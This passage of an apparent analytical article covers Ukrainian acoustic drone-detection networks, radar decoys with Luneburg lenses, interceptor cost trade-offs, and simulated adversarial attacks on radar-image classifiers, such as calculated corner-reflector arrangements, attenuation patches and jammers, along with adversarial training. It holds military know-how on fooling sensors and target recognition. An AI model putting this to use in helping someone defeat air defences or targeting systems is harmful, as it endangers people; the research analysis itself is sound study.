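f = number of blades × revolutions per minute / 60

A two-bladed propeller at 6,000 revolutions per minute (an illustrative figure) produces a tone at 200 Hz and weaker ones at 400 Hz, 600 Hz and so on. Air absorbs high frequencies more than low ones, so at long range the software has to rely on the lowest tones. Vehicles and generators also produce tones at these low frequencies.

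One station with several microphones can measure a direction. If two microphones are a distance d apart and the sound arrives at angle θ to the line joining them, it reaches one of them earlier by

delay = d cos θ / 343 seconds

where 343 metres per second is the speed of sound. For microphones 20 centimetres apart, a delay of 0.29 milliseconds means an angle of 60 degrees. The directions from two stations cross at the drone. Stations can also compare arrival times with each other, which gives a position without any of them measuring a direction.

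Shulman simulated an array of eight microphones estimating the direction of a drone. When the drone was as loud as the background, the estimate was off by less than one degree. When the background was ten times as strong, the error was between 1.6 and 4 degrees, depending on the method. At 3 km, an error of 4 degrees is about 210 metres sideways, which is accurate enough to send a gun team to the right place but not to aim the gun.

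The American general James Hecker, quoted by the Ukrainian technology site ITC.ua, says a central computer analyses the microphone data and sends the drones' flight paths to tablets carried by mobile gun teams, whose members need only six hours of training. The network therefore detects and tracks drones mainly before anyone sees them.

Zvook, a second Ukrainian network, puts its microphones in curved "acoustic mirrors" half a metre across, which concentrate the sound. Militarnyi's *NATO Shows Interest in Ukrainian Acoustic Detection Networks for Air Defense* gives a range of up to 5 km for a drone and 7 km for a cruise missile. An article from a US Army journal on DVIDS, a military media service, says that Zvook was renamed Sky Fortress, but UNITED24 Media's *Sky Fortress* describes them as two systems and says Zvook covers 5% of Ukraine. The second version is more likely, because researchers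 at Zvook were still publishing under that name in 2026.

Published figures for Sky Fortress have grown since The War Zone's *Ukraine Using Thousands Of Networked Microphones To Track Russian Drones* reported Hecker's first public description of the system. Defense One's *Ukraine's cheap sensors are helping troops fight off waves of Russian drones* (2024) and Militarnyi's *Lithuania Deploys Ukrainian SkyFortress Acoustic Drone Detection System* (2026) give later figures.

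| Date | Sensors | Cost of each | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 6,000 | not given | The War Zone |
| July 2024 | almost 10,000 | under $500 | Defense One |
| July 2025 | about 14,000 | $400–1,000 | Militarnyi |
| November 2026 | 14,000–15,000 | under $1,000 (first version) | Kaszeta |

Spread evenly over Ukraine, 14,000 sensors would be about 6.5 km apart. At $1,000 each, they would cost $14 million, not counting communications, software and repairs.

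The most quoted result is that the defenders stopped 80 of 84 drones in one raid. It appears in NSATU's *Acoustic Sensor Systems for Artillery and Drone Threat Detection in Ukraine* (2026), a paper from a NATO support mission, drafted with AI tools from press reports. The paper says that full coverage would take 12,500 sensors but also that Ukraine already has 14,000, so it probably mixes figures from different dates. Even if the count of drones stopped is right, one raid cannot show how many of them the defenders would have found by radar alone.

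The networks also have weaknesses that don't depend on enemy action. According to *What is an acoustic drone detection system?*, from the US defence information centre DSIAC, such systems rely on a working mobile network. It lists background noise as the main challenge and telling enemy drones from friendly ones as another problem.

### Height, muffling and jet engines

The best-documented Russian adaptation is the use of faster drones. The Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* gives top speeds of 500 km/h for the jet-powered Geran-4 and 600 km/h for the Geran-5. Interception rates for the older propeller drones had peaked at around 95%, mainly because Ukraine had begun to ram them with cheap interceptor drones, but the jet drones outran those interceptors. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) counts about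 350 jet drone launches in June 2026 and 1,500 in July.

The faster a drone flies, the less useful its sound is, although speed does not make it quieter. Sound takes almost 15 seconds to travel 5 km. In that time a Geran-2 at full speed moves 750 metres from where it made the sound, and a Geran-4 moves 2 km. A single microphone that first detects a Geran-2 at 5 km gives about 83 seconds of warning before the drone is overhead, compared with 21 seconds for a Geran-4. Sensors can pass a warning ahead through the network, and software can correct for the delay once it has estimated the drone's speed, but a late or wrong estimate does more harm when the drone is faster.

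Ukraine's defences have since regained much of their effectiveness. In late September, *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026) put the share of jet drones shot down at 55%. A month later, *Ukraine intercepts nearly 60% of Russia's Geran-4 jet drones, General Staff says* (Murdoch, 2026) reported almost 60% and credited fighter aircraft, mobile gun teams and interceptor drones. From 22 to 28 November, Ukraine shot down 77% of jet drones and 91% of other drones, according to *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026). On 6 December, the Ukrainian commander-in-chief gave a figure of 80% for jet drones, as reported in *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (Fenbert, 2026).

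All of these figures come from Ukrainian officials. They cover the whole defence, so they can't show whether the microphones became better or worse at finding jets. The November comparison is also uneven, because the 91% includes drones that jamming stopped, while the 77% includes only those shot down.

Flying higher would make a drone harder to hear. If a microphone can pick up a drone 5 km away, a drone 3 km up is audible only within 4 km of the point beneath it, which cuts the area one sensor covers by 36%. But a radar antenna 10 metres above the ground has a clear line of sight to a drone at that height from almost 240 km away. Flying high also puts drones out of range of many guns, so a high-altitude raid would not by itself show that Russia was trying to avoid the microphones.

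A muffler that made a drone 6 dB quieter would halve the distance at which a microphone could detect it, so covering the same area would take four times as many sensors. But a muffler quietens only the exhaust, not the propeller. There is little evidence that Russia uses mufflers. In Ukrinform's *«Шахед», «Гербера» і «Пародія»*, from June 2026, a Ukrainian colonel who studies captured drones lists the upgrades to the Geran-2, including cheaper construction, resistance to jamming, AI and additional weapons, but does not mention a quieter engine.

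A new engine also causes a distribution shift for the classifier. A jet has no propeller, so it makes none of the blade tones that the older software looked for. Developers can retrain the classifier only after someone has recorded the new drone, so the software is likely to be outdated during the first raids. Recognising a jet may not be enough either, because the fighters hunting these drones are also jets.

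Lithuania announced a pilot version of Sky Fortress in October 2026 and is buying libraries of sound and radio signatures with it, according to Militarnyi. Those libraries will need the same updating.

### Foam and plywood drones with a large echo

Russia's two main decoys are the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) reports that both carry a Luneburg lens, which gives them a radar signature close to that of an armed Shahed. The lens is a ball that bends radio waves more strongly towards its centre. It focuses an incoming radar pulse on a reflector at the back, which sends the energy back the way it came. The lens therefore returns a far stronger echo than an ordinary ball of the same size, which scatters the energy in all directions.

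A radar that measures only echo strength, position and speed can show a foam decoy and a drone with a warhead as identical moving points. The decoy flies with the armed drones along plausible routes, and most air-defence radars resolve distance too coarsely to measure the length of an object a few metres long.

Estimates of the share of decoys in a raid vary. Maurin links to a statement by Ukraine's air force spokesman that put it at about 40%, and also cites media reports of 50%. For 22–28 November 2026, h.ua's *Українські сили оборони знешкодили 83% російських БпЛА за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026) gives more than 1,960 launches, of which 1,126 were jet-powered Shaheds. That leaves at most 43% for the Gerbera and Parodiya together, and their real share must have been lower because the remainder included armed propeller drones. The 50% figure therefore cannot have held that week unless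 some of the jets were decoys. For the whole month, Owl Insight's *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (2026) counts 6,421 drones in night raids, about 44% of them jets, which would allow a decoy share of up to 56%.

The growing use of jets therefore helps the defender distinguish some armed drones from decoys. Until Russia builds a jet-powered decoy, an object flying at 500 km/h is almost certainly armed, because propeller-driven decoys cannot keep up with a Geran-4. A slow object could still be either. Even correctly identifying the model may not show whether it is only a decoy, since Ukrinform calls the Gerbera a multi-purpose drone and only the Parodiya a pure imitator.

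### Deciding what is worth an interceptor

Terzi and Khomovska describe air defence as "an economic duel". Cheap drones and decoys use up interceptors and attention, which creates openings for more dangerous weapons. A simple rule describes the defender's choice. Let p be the chance that a drone is armed, D the damage it would be expected to do if it were armed and got through, and C the cost of an interceptor. Firing is worthwhile when

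p × D > C

The prices of interceptors and their targets show how much C matters. Maurin puts the price of the Sting, a Ukrainian interceptor drone, at $2,500 and that of a decoy at less than $10,000. In The War Zone, Hecker complained about using a $700,000 missile against a $5,000 drone.

Suppose that D is $1 million and that 40% of the drones are decoys. Suppose also that a classifier labels 90% of decoys and 90% of armed drones correctly. If it answers "decoy", the drone may still be one of the armed ones it got wrong, and the chance of that is

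0.6 × 0.1 / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 14%

The damage and the classifier's accuracy are illustrative.

| What the defender knows | Chance that the drone is armed | p × D | Fire a $2,500 drone? | Fire a $700,000 missile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the share of decoys | 60% | $600,000 | Yes | No |
| The classifier answers "armed" | 93% | $931,000 | Yes | Yes |
| The classifier answers "decoy" | 14% | $143,000 | Yes | No |

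The classifier's output determines whether to fire a missile, but it makes no difference for a Sting interceptor drone, which costs $2,500 and is worth launching even if the chance that the target is armed is only 0.3%. A decoy costs almost $10,000, so its owner loses more than the defender each time a Sting brings one down. Cheap interceptors are in this sense a counter-countermeasure, even though the sensors remain as easy to fool as before.

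The rule assumes that an interceptor always hits. Some miss, so p × D should be multiplied by the chance of a hit. If that chance is 70%, the missile is no longer worth firing even at a drone labelled "armed" (0.7 × $931,000 is about $652,000). D also depends on where the drone is heading. If it could cause $10 million of damage to a power station, the missile is worth firing even if the drone is labelled "decoy". The rule also leaves out human lives, which have no agreed price, and commanders will not put a dollar value on a block of flats.

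An interceptor missile's price can also understate the loss from firing it. If stocks are low, firing one at a Gerbera can leave none for a cruise missile that arrives an hour later.

Even cheap interceptors are limited, since each needs a crew within reach of the target. In a hypothetical raid of 60 armed drones and 40 decoys, crews can launch 60 interceptors, each with an 80% chance of a hit. If they choose targets at random, about 31 armed drones get through. If they first attack everything that the 90% classifier labels "armed", about 17 get through. Recognising decoys therefore still matters when crews and time are short, even if money is not.

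Jet drones bring back part of the old problem because the defender must use fighters, missiles or faster interceptors against them. An engineer quoted by the Kyiv Independent said that faster prototypes cost little more than existing models. If that holds in mass production, C will remain low.

### Acoustic classifiers in noise and on new microphones

Recognising a drone by sound is easy in quiet conditions. In *Radar and Acoustic Sensor Fusion using a Transformer Encoder*, Ganganath, Sankalpa and colleagues (2026) recorded four types of commercial drone outdoors with a small radar and a directional microphone. They trained a neural network to detect whether a drone was present and identify its type. They then added random noise to the data. At the highest noise level in the paper's table, a signal-to-noise ratio of 6 dB, the signal was still about four times as strong as the noise.

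| Signal relative to noise | Drone present, sound only | Drone present, sound and radar | Drone type, sound only | Drone type, sound and radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 99.9% | 100% | 84.3% | 100% |
| 24 dB | 96.7% | 99.9% | 39.5% | 59.7% |
| 12 dB | 87.4% | 95.9% | 27.7% | 49.9% |
| 6 dB | 77.8% | 93.6% | 25.3% | 39.1% |

With sound alone, noise reduced the identification of drone types to the level of guessing among four. Adding the radar restored most of the ability to detect a drone but much less of the ability to identify it, as the radar alone identified only 16.3% of types correctly. This weakness matters in a raid because telling a Gerbera from a Shahed requires identifying the drone's type.

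The perfect scores without added noise may overstate accuracy. The researchers held back 15% of their data for testing but do not report keeping whole flights separate, so the training and test sets may contain data from the same flight. The neighbouring frames in the helicopter images raise the same doubt.

A public collection of drone sounds contains 1,332 drone files cut from 257 continuous recordings. If neighbouring pieces end up in both training and test data, a model can score well by recognising the background of a particular recording. Shulman compared the usual split with one that kept related recordings together. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the detection rate of a simple classifier fell from 93.7% to 87.5%, so it missed about twice as many drones. A neural network's rate fell only from 97.9% to 96.8%. Even the corrected test was fairly easy, because the non-drone sounds were everyday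 noises and speech rather than engines.

Drones are harder to detect in battlefield recordings. Vilhurin, Sydorskyi and Shevtsov (2026), in *Acoustic UAV Detection in Battlefield Scenarios*, used more than 300,000 nine-second clips from Zvook. Most came from tower microphones, 10 to 40 metres up, that mainly record Shahed-type drones and aircraft. But the researchers wanted to detect the small drones used at the front, with portable microphones about a metre above the ground that also pick up speech, music and machinery. The smaller of the two training sets had only 441 clips of small drones.

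They measured success with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are right) and recall (the share of drones found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Zvook's existing model scored 96% on winter recordings, some of them made during field tests. On spring recordings, all made in combat zones and at new locations, it scored 69% and missed 40% of the drones. The drones sounded much the same in both sets, so the distribution shift came mainly from background noise.

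Mixing background noise from both kinds of microphone into the training clips helped most. It raised the score on the spring recordings from 59.7% to 75.6% but lowered it on the winter recordings from 96.2% to 83.2%. A developer who had only the winter data would probably have rejected the change. By making further changes and combining two models, the researchers reached 82.2%, though the system still missed about a quarter of the small drones.

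### How many false alarms a network can tolerate

Drones are absent most of the time, so even a low false alarm rate produces many false alerts. *Improving Acoustic Drone Detection Generalization Through Pretraining and Data Augmentation* (Reuter, Ohlenbusch and Rollwage, 2026) gives the example of a detector that makes a decision every second. With a false alarm rate of 1%, one microphone would produce about 36 false alerts an hour, and a network of 14,000 would produce around 500,000.

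An operator can't use such a stream directly, so tracking software has to merge and filter the alerts first. This filtering removes many isolated errors, but it takes time, which is scarce against jets, and it works less well when the cause of an error persists. With the threshold set for a 1% false alarm rate, Reuter and colleagues' detector reacted to 16% of the chainsaw clips and 14% of the insect clips, probably because chainsaws and insects both make a steady sound similar to a drone's. But a chainsaw stays in one place, so tracking should eventually reject it.

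A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but shortens the detection range. At the 1% setting, the detector found 99% of small commercial drones within 50 metres, 52% at 100 to 150 metres and only 3% at 150 to 200 metres. Basing each decision on two seconds of sound raised the last figure to 13%. Shaheds are reportedly detected at much longer ranges, but the same trade-off applies. On recordings from unfamiliar places and microphones, the detection rate averaged 82.5% and fell to 66% in the hardest collection.

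### When a second sensor helps

Combining radar and sound works best when the two sensors make different mistakes. A bird can produce a radar echo like a small drone's, and a chainsaw sounds like an engine, but the bird makes no engine noise and the chainsaw does not fly. Suppose each sensor reports 80% of armed drones and their errors are independent. All figures in the table are illustrative.

| Object | Radar reports a drone | Sound reports a drone | Both do | At least one does |
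|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed drone | 80% | 80% | 64% | 96% |
| Bird | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 11% |
| Chainsaw | 1% | 16% | 0.2% | 17% |
| Decoy with a lens and an engine | 80% | 80% | 64% | 96% |

A defender who raises the alarm only when both sensors agree gets almost no false alarms from birds and chainsaws, but misses a third of the armed drones. Raising the alarm when either sensor detects a drone catches nearly all the armed drones, but brings back the false alarms. A trained network such as Ganganath and colleagues' can provide a compromise between these rules, and can give more weight to the radar when the sound is noisy.

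None of the rules helps with the decoy in the last row. It needs an engine and a propeller to fly among Shaheds, and these make a suitable sound without any special equipment. The lens supplies the radar echo. The software treats the sound and the echo as independent evidence, although the same designer arranged both, so their agreement makes the wrong answer look more certain. A silent balloon with a reflector would be easier to reject.

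Sound could still distinguish the two drones if their engines differ enough. But the radar-and-sound experiment suggests that noise destroys this kind of detail first, and Zvook's published categories group Shaheds with other long-range drones. An enemy could also use a similar-sounding engine or play a recording, and Vilhurin and colleagues mention sound mimicry as a threat.

Maurin, who served in Ukraine and then founded a company that develops decoys, expects a system trained on confirmed examples to recognise a known fake signature, but argues that the decoy may still use up analysts' attention or computing capacity before the system rejects it. Maurin presents both effects as hypotheses rather than battlefield results.

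A more promising check is to measure something that the decoy's designer has not copied. An interceptor drone's camera can show the target's shape at close range, but only after the defender has launched the interceptor, and attackers can also deceive combined visible and thermal detectors. According to the Kyiv Independent, the Alexa Spatium, a jet-powered interceptor that entered Ukrainian service in August 2026, can be reused if it does not attack anything. A defender could use such an interceptor to inspect a suspected decoy and leave it alone, paying for the flight but not for a replacement interceptor.

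## Simulated attacks on classifiers of radar images

A foam Gerbera can pass for an armed Shahed on a radar that measures only echo strength, position and speed. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) provides much more information because it combines echoes received along a flight path into a detailed image. Trained classifiers can use these images to tell one type of vehicle from another. Researchers have developed many attacks that make these classifiers fail, some on more than 90% of images, but so far only in computer simulations.

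### How SAR forms an image

An ordinary radar measures distance finely but direction coarsely. The beam from an antenna D metres wide spreads as it travels, and at distance R its width is roughly

Rλ / D

At a wavelength of 3.1 centimetres, a one-metre antenna produces a beam about 156 metres wide at a range of 5 kilometres, so several vehicles parked side by side would merge into one echo.

SAR solves this by moving the antenna. An aircraft or satellite sends out pulses as it flies and records the strength and phase of each echo, the phase being the point in the wave's cycle at which the echo arrives. Suppose a point on the ground is r₀ metres from the flight path at its closest. When the aircraft is x metres along the path from that closest position, the echo's phase is

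φ(x) = −(4π / λ) × √(r₀² + x²)

Every point on the ground therefore produces its own sequence of phases as the aircraft passes. To find the brightness of one point, the software undoes the phase shifts expected from that point and adds up the echoes. Echoes from that point then add in step, while echoes from elsewhere mostly cancel. Practical algorithms do this for the whole image at once.

A flight path of length L works like a very long antenna and separates objects about

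λR / (2L)

apart along the path. To separate objects 30 centimetres apart at 5 km, the aircraft has to collect echoes over about 260 metres, which takes roughly five seconds at 50 metres per second. Resolution in distance depends on the range of frequencies in the pulse. A range of 591 MHz gives about 25 centimetres.

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) works at night and through cloud. Its principle dates from 1951, according to *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), and the first SAR satellite, Seasat-A, went into orbit in 1978.

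### Why the images are hard to read

A SAR image looks like a grainy black-and-white photograph, but the brightness of each spot shows how strongly it returned the radar signal. A flat armour plate reflects the pulse away and looks dark unless it faces the radar. A right-angled corner between two plates sends the pulse back and looks bright. When the viewing direction changes by a few degrees, some bright points fade and others appear.

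The radar's height also affects the image. A vehicle blocks the signal and casts a radar shadow on the ground behind it. The shadow's length is the vehicle's height divided by the tangent of the depression angle (the angle at which the radar looks down). A vehicle 2.5 metres high casts a shadow of 9.3 metres at 15 degrees but only 2.5 metres at 45 degrees. The top of a tall object can appear closer to the radar than its base, because the echo from the top returns sooner. The grain in radar images, called speckle, arises because waves from many small reflections within one pixel add or cancel.

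Zhou and colleagues cite these effects as reasons people find SAR images hard to interpret. There are also a great many images, with one company, ICEYE, operating 48 SAR satellites by June 2025, according to Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*. Users therefore depend on software, and an attacker can exploit that dependence. A bright spot that would look odd in a photograph may not look suspicious in a SAR image.

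The software usually works in stages. A design from 1993 first discards areas that obviously contain no target, then separates likely targets from natural clutter, and finally classifies what remains. Most of the attacks described here act on the final stage and start with an image already cropped around a vehicle.

### What classifiers learn from MSTAR

Most of this research uses MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a collection of radar images. DARPA and the US Air Force Research Laboratory produced it in the 1990s by flying a radar past ten types of ground vehicle, including tanks, armoured personnel carriers, a truck and a bulldozer. In the standard test, a network trains on images taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees and classifies images taken at 15 degrees. For several years, networks have classified about 99% of the test images correctly.

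That score overstates how well the classifiers recognise vehicles. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained and tested a modern network on MSTAR images with the vehicle blacked out, leaving only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide around the edge. The network still identified the missing vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

The network could do this because all MSTAR images of a given type show the same scene from different directions, so the ground helps identify the vehicle. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, found that training and test images have similar ground textures and similar contrast between vehicle and ground. The survey *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020) adds that developers know the test images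 in advance and can tune their methods to them.

Shaya repeated the experiment on ATRNet-STAR, a newer Chinese collection with 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene.

| Image given to the network | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, same scenes in training and test | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1% | 90.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle removed | 73.3% | 63.3% | 6.9% |
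| Vehicle only | 98.5% | 87.3% | 30.8% |
| Guessing | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

In new scenes the network did better without the background, so the background was now misleading it. A second network, pretrained on about 180,000 SAR images, depended on the background even more and still scored 79.2% on MSTAR with the vehicle removed.

Changes in depression angle caused similar losses. With the amount of training data held constant, accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Shaya also tested an image library with gaps, in which 30 vehicle types had training images at the test angle and ten did not. When the nearest training images of those ten types were 45 degrees from the test angle, the network recognised only 9.0% of their test images and assigned 89.5% to one of the 30 types it had learned at that angle. A weapon with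 such a library could mistake an unfamiliar civilian lorry for a vehicle on its target list, even if nobody was trying to deceive it.

These failures result from distribution shifts. They complicate the study of deliberate attacks, because a change near a vehicle may fool a classifier by altering how the ground appears in the image, if the classifier relies on the ground. If so, the same change might have much less effect on a classifier trained to ignore the ground.

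### Altering pixels and altering scenes

The simplest attacks edit the finished image. In *Adversarial attack on GNN-based SAR image classifier* (Ye, Kannan and colleagues, 2023), changing each pixel's brightness by less than 3/255 of the full range reduced a network's accuracy from 99.09% to 11.79%. *SRAW-Attack* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) instead warps the image slightly, with separate limits for the vehicle and the background.

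Someone standing beside a tank cannot do either, because the image forms inside the enemy's computer. *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers* (Ye, Kannan and colleagues, 2023) therefore argues that attacks should use only changes people can make to a scene, such as placing extra objects around the target. *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (2022) criticizes methods copied from research on ordinary photographs for the same reason.

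An attacker who uses a real object to alter a SAR image cannot set neighbouring pixels independently, because the object's echo produces a bright spot whose shape depends on the radar and the processing. The spot also brightens and fades as the viewing direction changes.

Even attacks that imitate real reflections can break these rules. Lemeire and colleagues point out that the 2022 method sometimes puts artificial bright points inside the vehicle's radar shadow, where an object would receive no signal to reflect. A Chinese survey from 2024, *SAR目标识别对抗攻击综述*, calls such work "pseudo-physical" because it adds the physics of reflection to the finished image without modelling the signal through the whole imaging process.

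### Reflectors that work from unknown directions

SAIPAS, an attack that Lemeire and colleagues developed with US Air Force funding, follows the signal through that process. It uses corner reflectors, metal shapes that navies also use as decoys. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker knew the radar's direction and could point the reflectors at it, whereas SAIPAS searches for one arrangement that works from all sides.

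The calculation has five steps:

1. The program proposes an arrangement of reflectors on and around one type of vehicle.
2. It calculates each reflector's echo from many directions, including signals that bounce off two or three of its plates.
3. It passes these echoes through a model of the radar and its image processing, then adds the resulting bright spots to real MSTAR images from the same directions.
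4. It gives the combined images to the classifier and measures the error.
5. It changes the arrangement and repeats the process, favouring arrangements that cause larger errors.

Write xₙ for the real image from direction n, y for the correct label and rₙ(Θ) for the simulated image of reflectors in arrangement Θ. The program then looks for the Θ that gives the largest average error over N directions:

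maximise (1/N) × Σ Loss( f(xₙ + rₙ(Θ)), y )

This resembles the general formula for an adversarial example, but the attacker has much less freedom. Thirteen numbers describe an arrangement of four reflectors, whereas a pixel attack could change 16,384 values in an image of 128 by 128 pixels.

The main target was AConvNet, a small network designed for SAR, which classified 99.6% of unaltered test images correctly. The fooling rate counts only images that the network had classified correctly before the attack.

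| Reflectors | Attacker's knowledge of the viewing direction | Arrangement | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | None | Random | 7.4% |
| 3 | None | Calculated | 40.7% |
| 4 | None | Calculated | 69.1% |
| 8 | None | Calculated | 82.2% |
| 1 | Within 45 degrees | Calculated | 47.3% |
| 1 | Exact | Calculated | up to 99.2% |

Each reflector returns a strong echo over about a quarter of a circle, so three leave some directions uncovered. With eight, the radar always receives strong echoes from at least two.

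In the last row, the attacker knows the direction. Lemeire and colleagues write that several earlier studies tested their attacks only in this situation. Knowing the direction explains only part of the gap between 69.1% and 99.2%. The test behind the 99.2% was also easier, because each arrangement was tested on the same image used to calculate it.

The random arrangement fooled AConvNet only 7.4% of the time, although it had the same number of reflectors and they covered the same range of directions. Most of the attack's effect therefore comes from fitting the arrangement to the network's particular weaknesses, rather than from adding bright spots to the image. The attack is also unlikely to have worked merely by disturbing the background, because random reflectors disturb it too.

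The comparison is imperfect because the researchers randomised the tilt of the reflectors as well as their positions, so some of them probably returned weak echoes. Equally bright reflectors in random places would have been a stricter control. The experiment also did not test how quickly the rate falls from 69.1% towards 7.4% when a crew puts the reflectors slightly out of place.

### What the 69.1% means for a weapon

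SAIPAS counts any wrong label as a success. Eight of the ten MSTAR types are combat vehicles, so in many errors the network could be mistaking one legitimate target for another. A weapon that attacks any armoured vehicle would still strike a T-72 tank after classifying it as a T-62. The relevant measure of success against such a weapon would be the share of combat vehicles that the network labels as a truck or a bulldozer, or rejects altogether. The networks in this experiment had to choose one of the ten types, so they could not reject anything.

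The reflectors might also make the vehicle easier to find, because they add strong echoes, which the earlier stages of a recognition system are designed to detect. SAIPAS does not include those stages.

The test images came from the same flights past the same vehicles as the images used to calculate the arrangement. By default the program trained on views about 10 degrees apart, and the researchers tested the arrangement on the views in between. When the training views were 90 degrees apart, the fooling rate fell to 37.0%. These tests do not show whether an arrangement calculated for one T-72 would protect another with different equipment on its hull, in a different field.

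Lemeire and colleagues also ran black-box tests, trying each arrangement on networks other than the one used to calculate it. Arrangements calculated for AConvNet fooled AlexNet 76.9% of the time, more often than they fooled AConvNet itself. Arrangements calculated for the other networks generally fooled other networks less often, and MobileNetV2 was the hardest to fool.

However, all five networks had trained on MSTAR and had probably learned some of the same shortcuts. An army would train its classifier on its own secret images. The experiment therefore shows that the attack can transfer between network designs, but it did not test whether the attack can transfer between training datasets.

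The researchers list further limits. Their model adds the reflectors' echoes to the vehicle's and ignores signals that bounce between the two. It also ignores shadows, so a reflector behind the vehicle produces a bright spot in the simulation even if the hull would block the signal. At a depression angle of 15 degrees, a vehicle 2.5 metres high casts a 9-metre shadow, which could cover several possible reflector positions. The attacker must know the radar's technical specifications and place every reflector precisely. Reflectors at the calculated positions could obstruct the vehicle's moving parts or optical sensors, and a crew would have to set them up again after the vehicle moved.

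### Darkening ships instead of adding bright spots

*Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (Zhang, Qin and Wang, 2026) describes an attack on an earlier stage, the detector that finds ships in a larger image. The patch subtracts brightness from the area around a ship in a pattern calculated to disrupt the detector. The pattern's average strength depends on the brightness of that area, so that the result does not look obviously wrong.

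They tested the patch on 100 images with YOLOv5-M, a general-purpose detector. Their main measure was mAP50, a score out of 100 that combines precision and recall. A detection counts as correct if its box overlaps the true box by at least half.

| Measure | No attack | Best rival patch | Attenuation patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| mAP50 | 97.9 | 64.0 | 37.2 |
| Share of ships missed | 4.0% | 30.4% | 41.3% |
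| False detections per image | 0.04 | 0.67 | 1.02 |

(The text of the paper gives 96.7 for the score without an attack, but the difference is too small to matter here.)

The patch that darkened ships caused the detector to miss ships and also to report about one false ship per image, so it had the effects of both concealment and decoys. For a weapon, the false ships could matter more than the missed ones, because the weapon might attack something at a false position.

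The comparison with rival patches was uneven because Zhang and colleagues used the true position and size of each ship to place their own patch but placed the others at random. Some rival patches may have missed the ships entirely. The fall from 97.9 to 37.2 does not depend on this comparison. Their patch also lowered the scores of five other YOLO models that the researchers had not used to design it.

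Reflectors can produce the bright spots in SAIPAS, but darkening a ship requires removing energy from the image. The researchers envisage a jammer whose signal would combine with the ship's echo to produce the desired pattern, but they did not build or simulate one.

Doing so would be difficult, because radio waves cancel only if they arrive almost exactly out of step. If the jammer's wave is as strong as the echo but misses perfect opposition by an angle φ, the strength that remains, as a fraction of the original, is

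2 × sin(φ / 2)

A phase error of 60 degrees leaves the echo as strong as before, and a larger one makes the ship brighter. The images in this experiment came from satellite radar with a wavelength of about 5.5 centimetres, so 60 degrees corresponds to an error of about 9 millimetres in the signal's path length. Rolling moves a ship at sea by much more than that, and a real ship has many reflecting parts, each with its own phase.

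Jamming that adds false features to an image is less demanding. In *An Active Jammer-Based Adversarial Attack Method Against SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues simulated a jammer that fooled six MSTAR classifiers 90.88% of the time on average. Attacks designed on one network transferred to others at rates of up to 75.57%. In the same tests, the method that Ye and colleagues designed around realistic objects averaged 89.50%, and AutoAttack, a standard pixel attack, averaged 92.78%. Restricting the attacker to changes with a physical explanation therefore lowered the success rate only slightly in simulation.

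But the jammer program calculates a separate signal for every image, so in use the attacker would have to know in advance what image the radar was about to form. SAIPAS does not use that knowledge, which probably explains much of its lower score.

### Why simulation may not carry over

Lemeire and colleagues state that nobody has physically demonstrated an attack of this kind on a SAR system, and that the published literature contains no validated flight test. Their revised paper cites a web page they consulted on 6 October 2026, so the statement is recent. It still appears to hold in early December 2026, although armed forces may have run secret trials.

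*Amplitude Modulation-Guided Adversarial Example Generation Method for SAR Imagery*, also from 2026, describes an attack that adjusts the strength of reflecting points on the target itself. The attack succeeded 35.81% of the time on average against ten networks. The researchers checked it by simulating the radar's echoes, but did not test it outside simulation.

Corner reflectors are a proven countermeasure, but nobody has publicly shown that a calculated arrangement of them can make a trained classifier mislabel a real vehicle as a real radar flies past. Such a test would be fairly simple in outline. Researchers would image a vehicle with no reflectors, with reflectors placed at random and with reflectors in the calculated positions, from many directions and on several kinds of ground. Comparing the random and calculated arrangements would show whether the calculation has any added effect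 outside simulation.

There is evidence that simulated echoes can mislead researchers. *SATEN* (Doom, Szul and Borth, 2023) studied "spoofing", in which an attacker adds the expected echoes of a virtual vehicle to an image of real ground. Networks trained on real vehicles did not classify the virtual ones accurately. Networks may therefore respond to small differences between calculated and measured echoes that are unrelated to the vehicle's shape. SAIPAS also adds calculated echoes to measured images, so the same problem could affect its results. The 7.4% for random reflectors suggests that the effect is small, because those images also contained calculated echoes.

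### Defences and attackers who know about them

A defence can look strong simply because the attacker in the experiment ignored it. The best-known defence, adversarial training, does face an attacker who knows the defended model. During training, a program repeatedly calculates the most damaging change to each image, and the network learns to classify the altered image correctly. If θ stands for the network's internal numbers, training looks for

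the θ that minimises the average of [ the largest Loss( f(x + δ), y ) for any ‖δ‖ ≤ b ]

In *ARMOR*, Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained three networks this way and then attacked them with full knowledge of each network. The attack could change every pixel by up to 8/255 of the brightness range.

| Network | MSTAR, unaltered | MSTAR, attacked | Ship images, unaltered | Ship images, attacked |
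|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attn-CNN | 97.6% | 75.7% | 54.5% | 42.4% |
| AlexNet | 92.3% | 75.4% | 45.0% | 39.0% |
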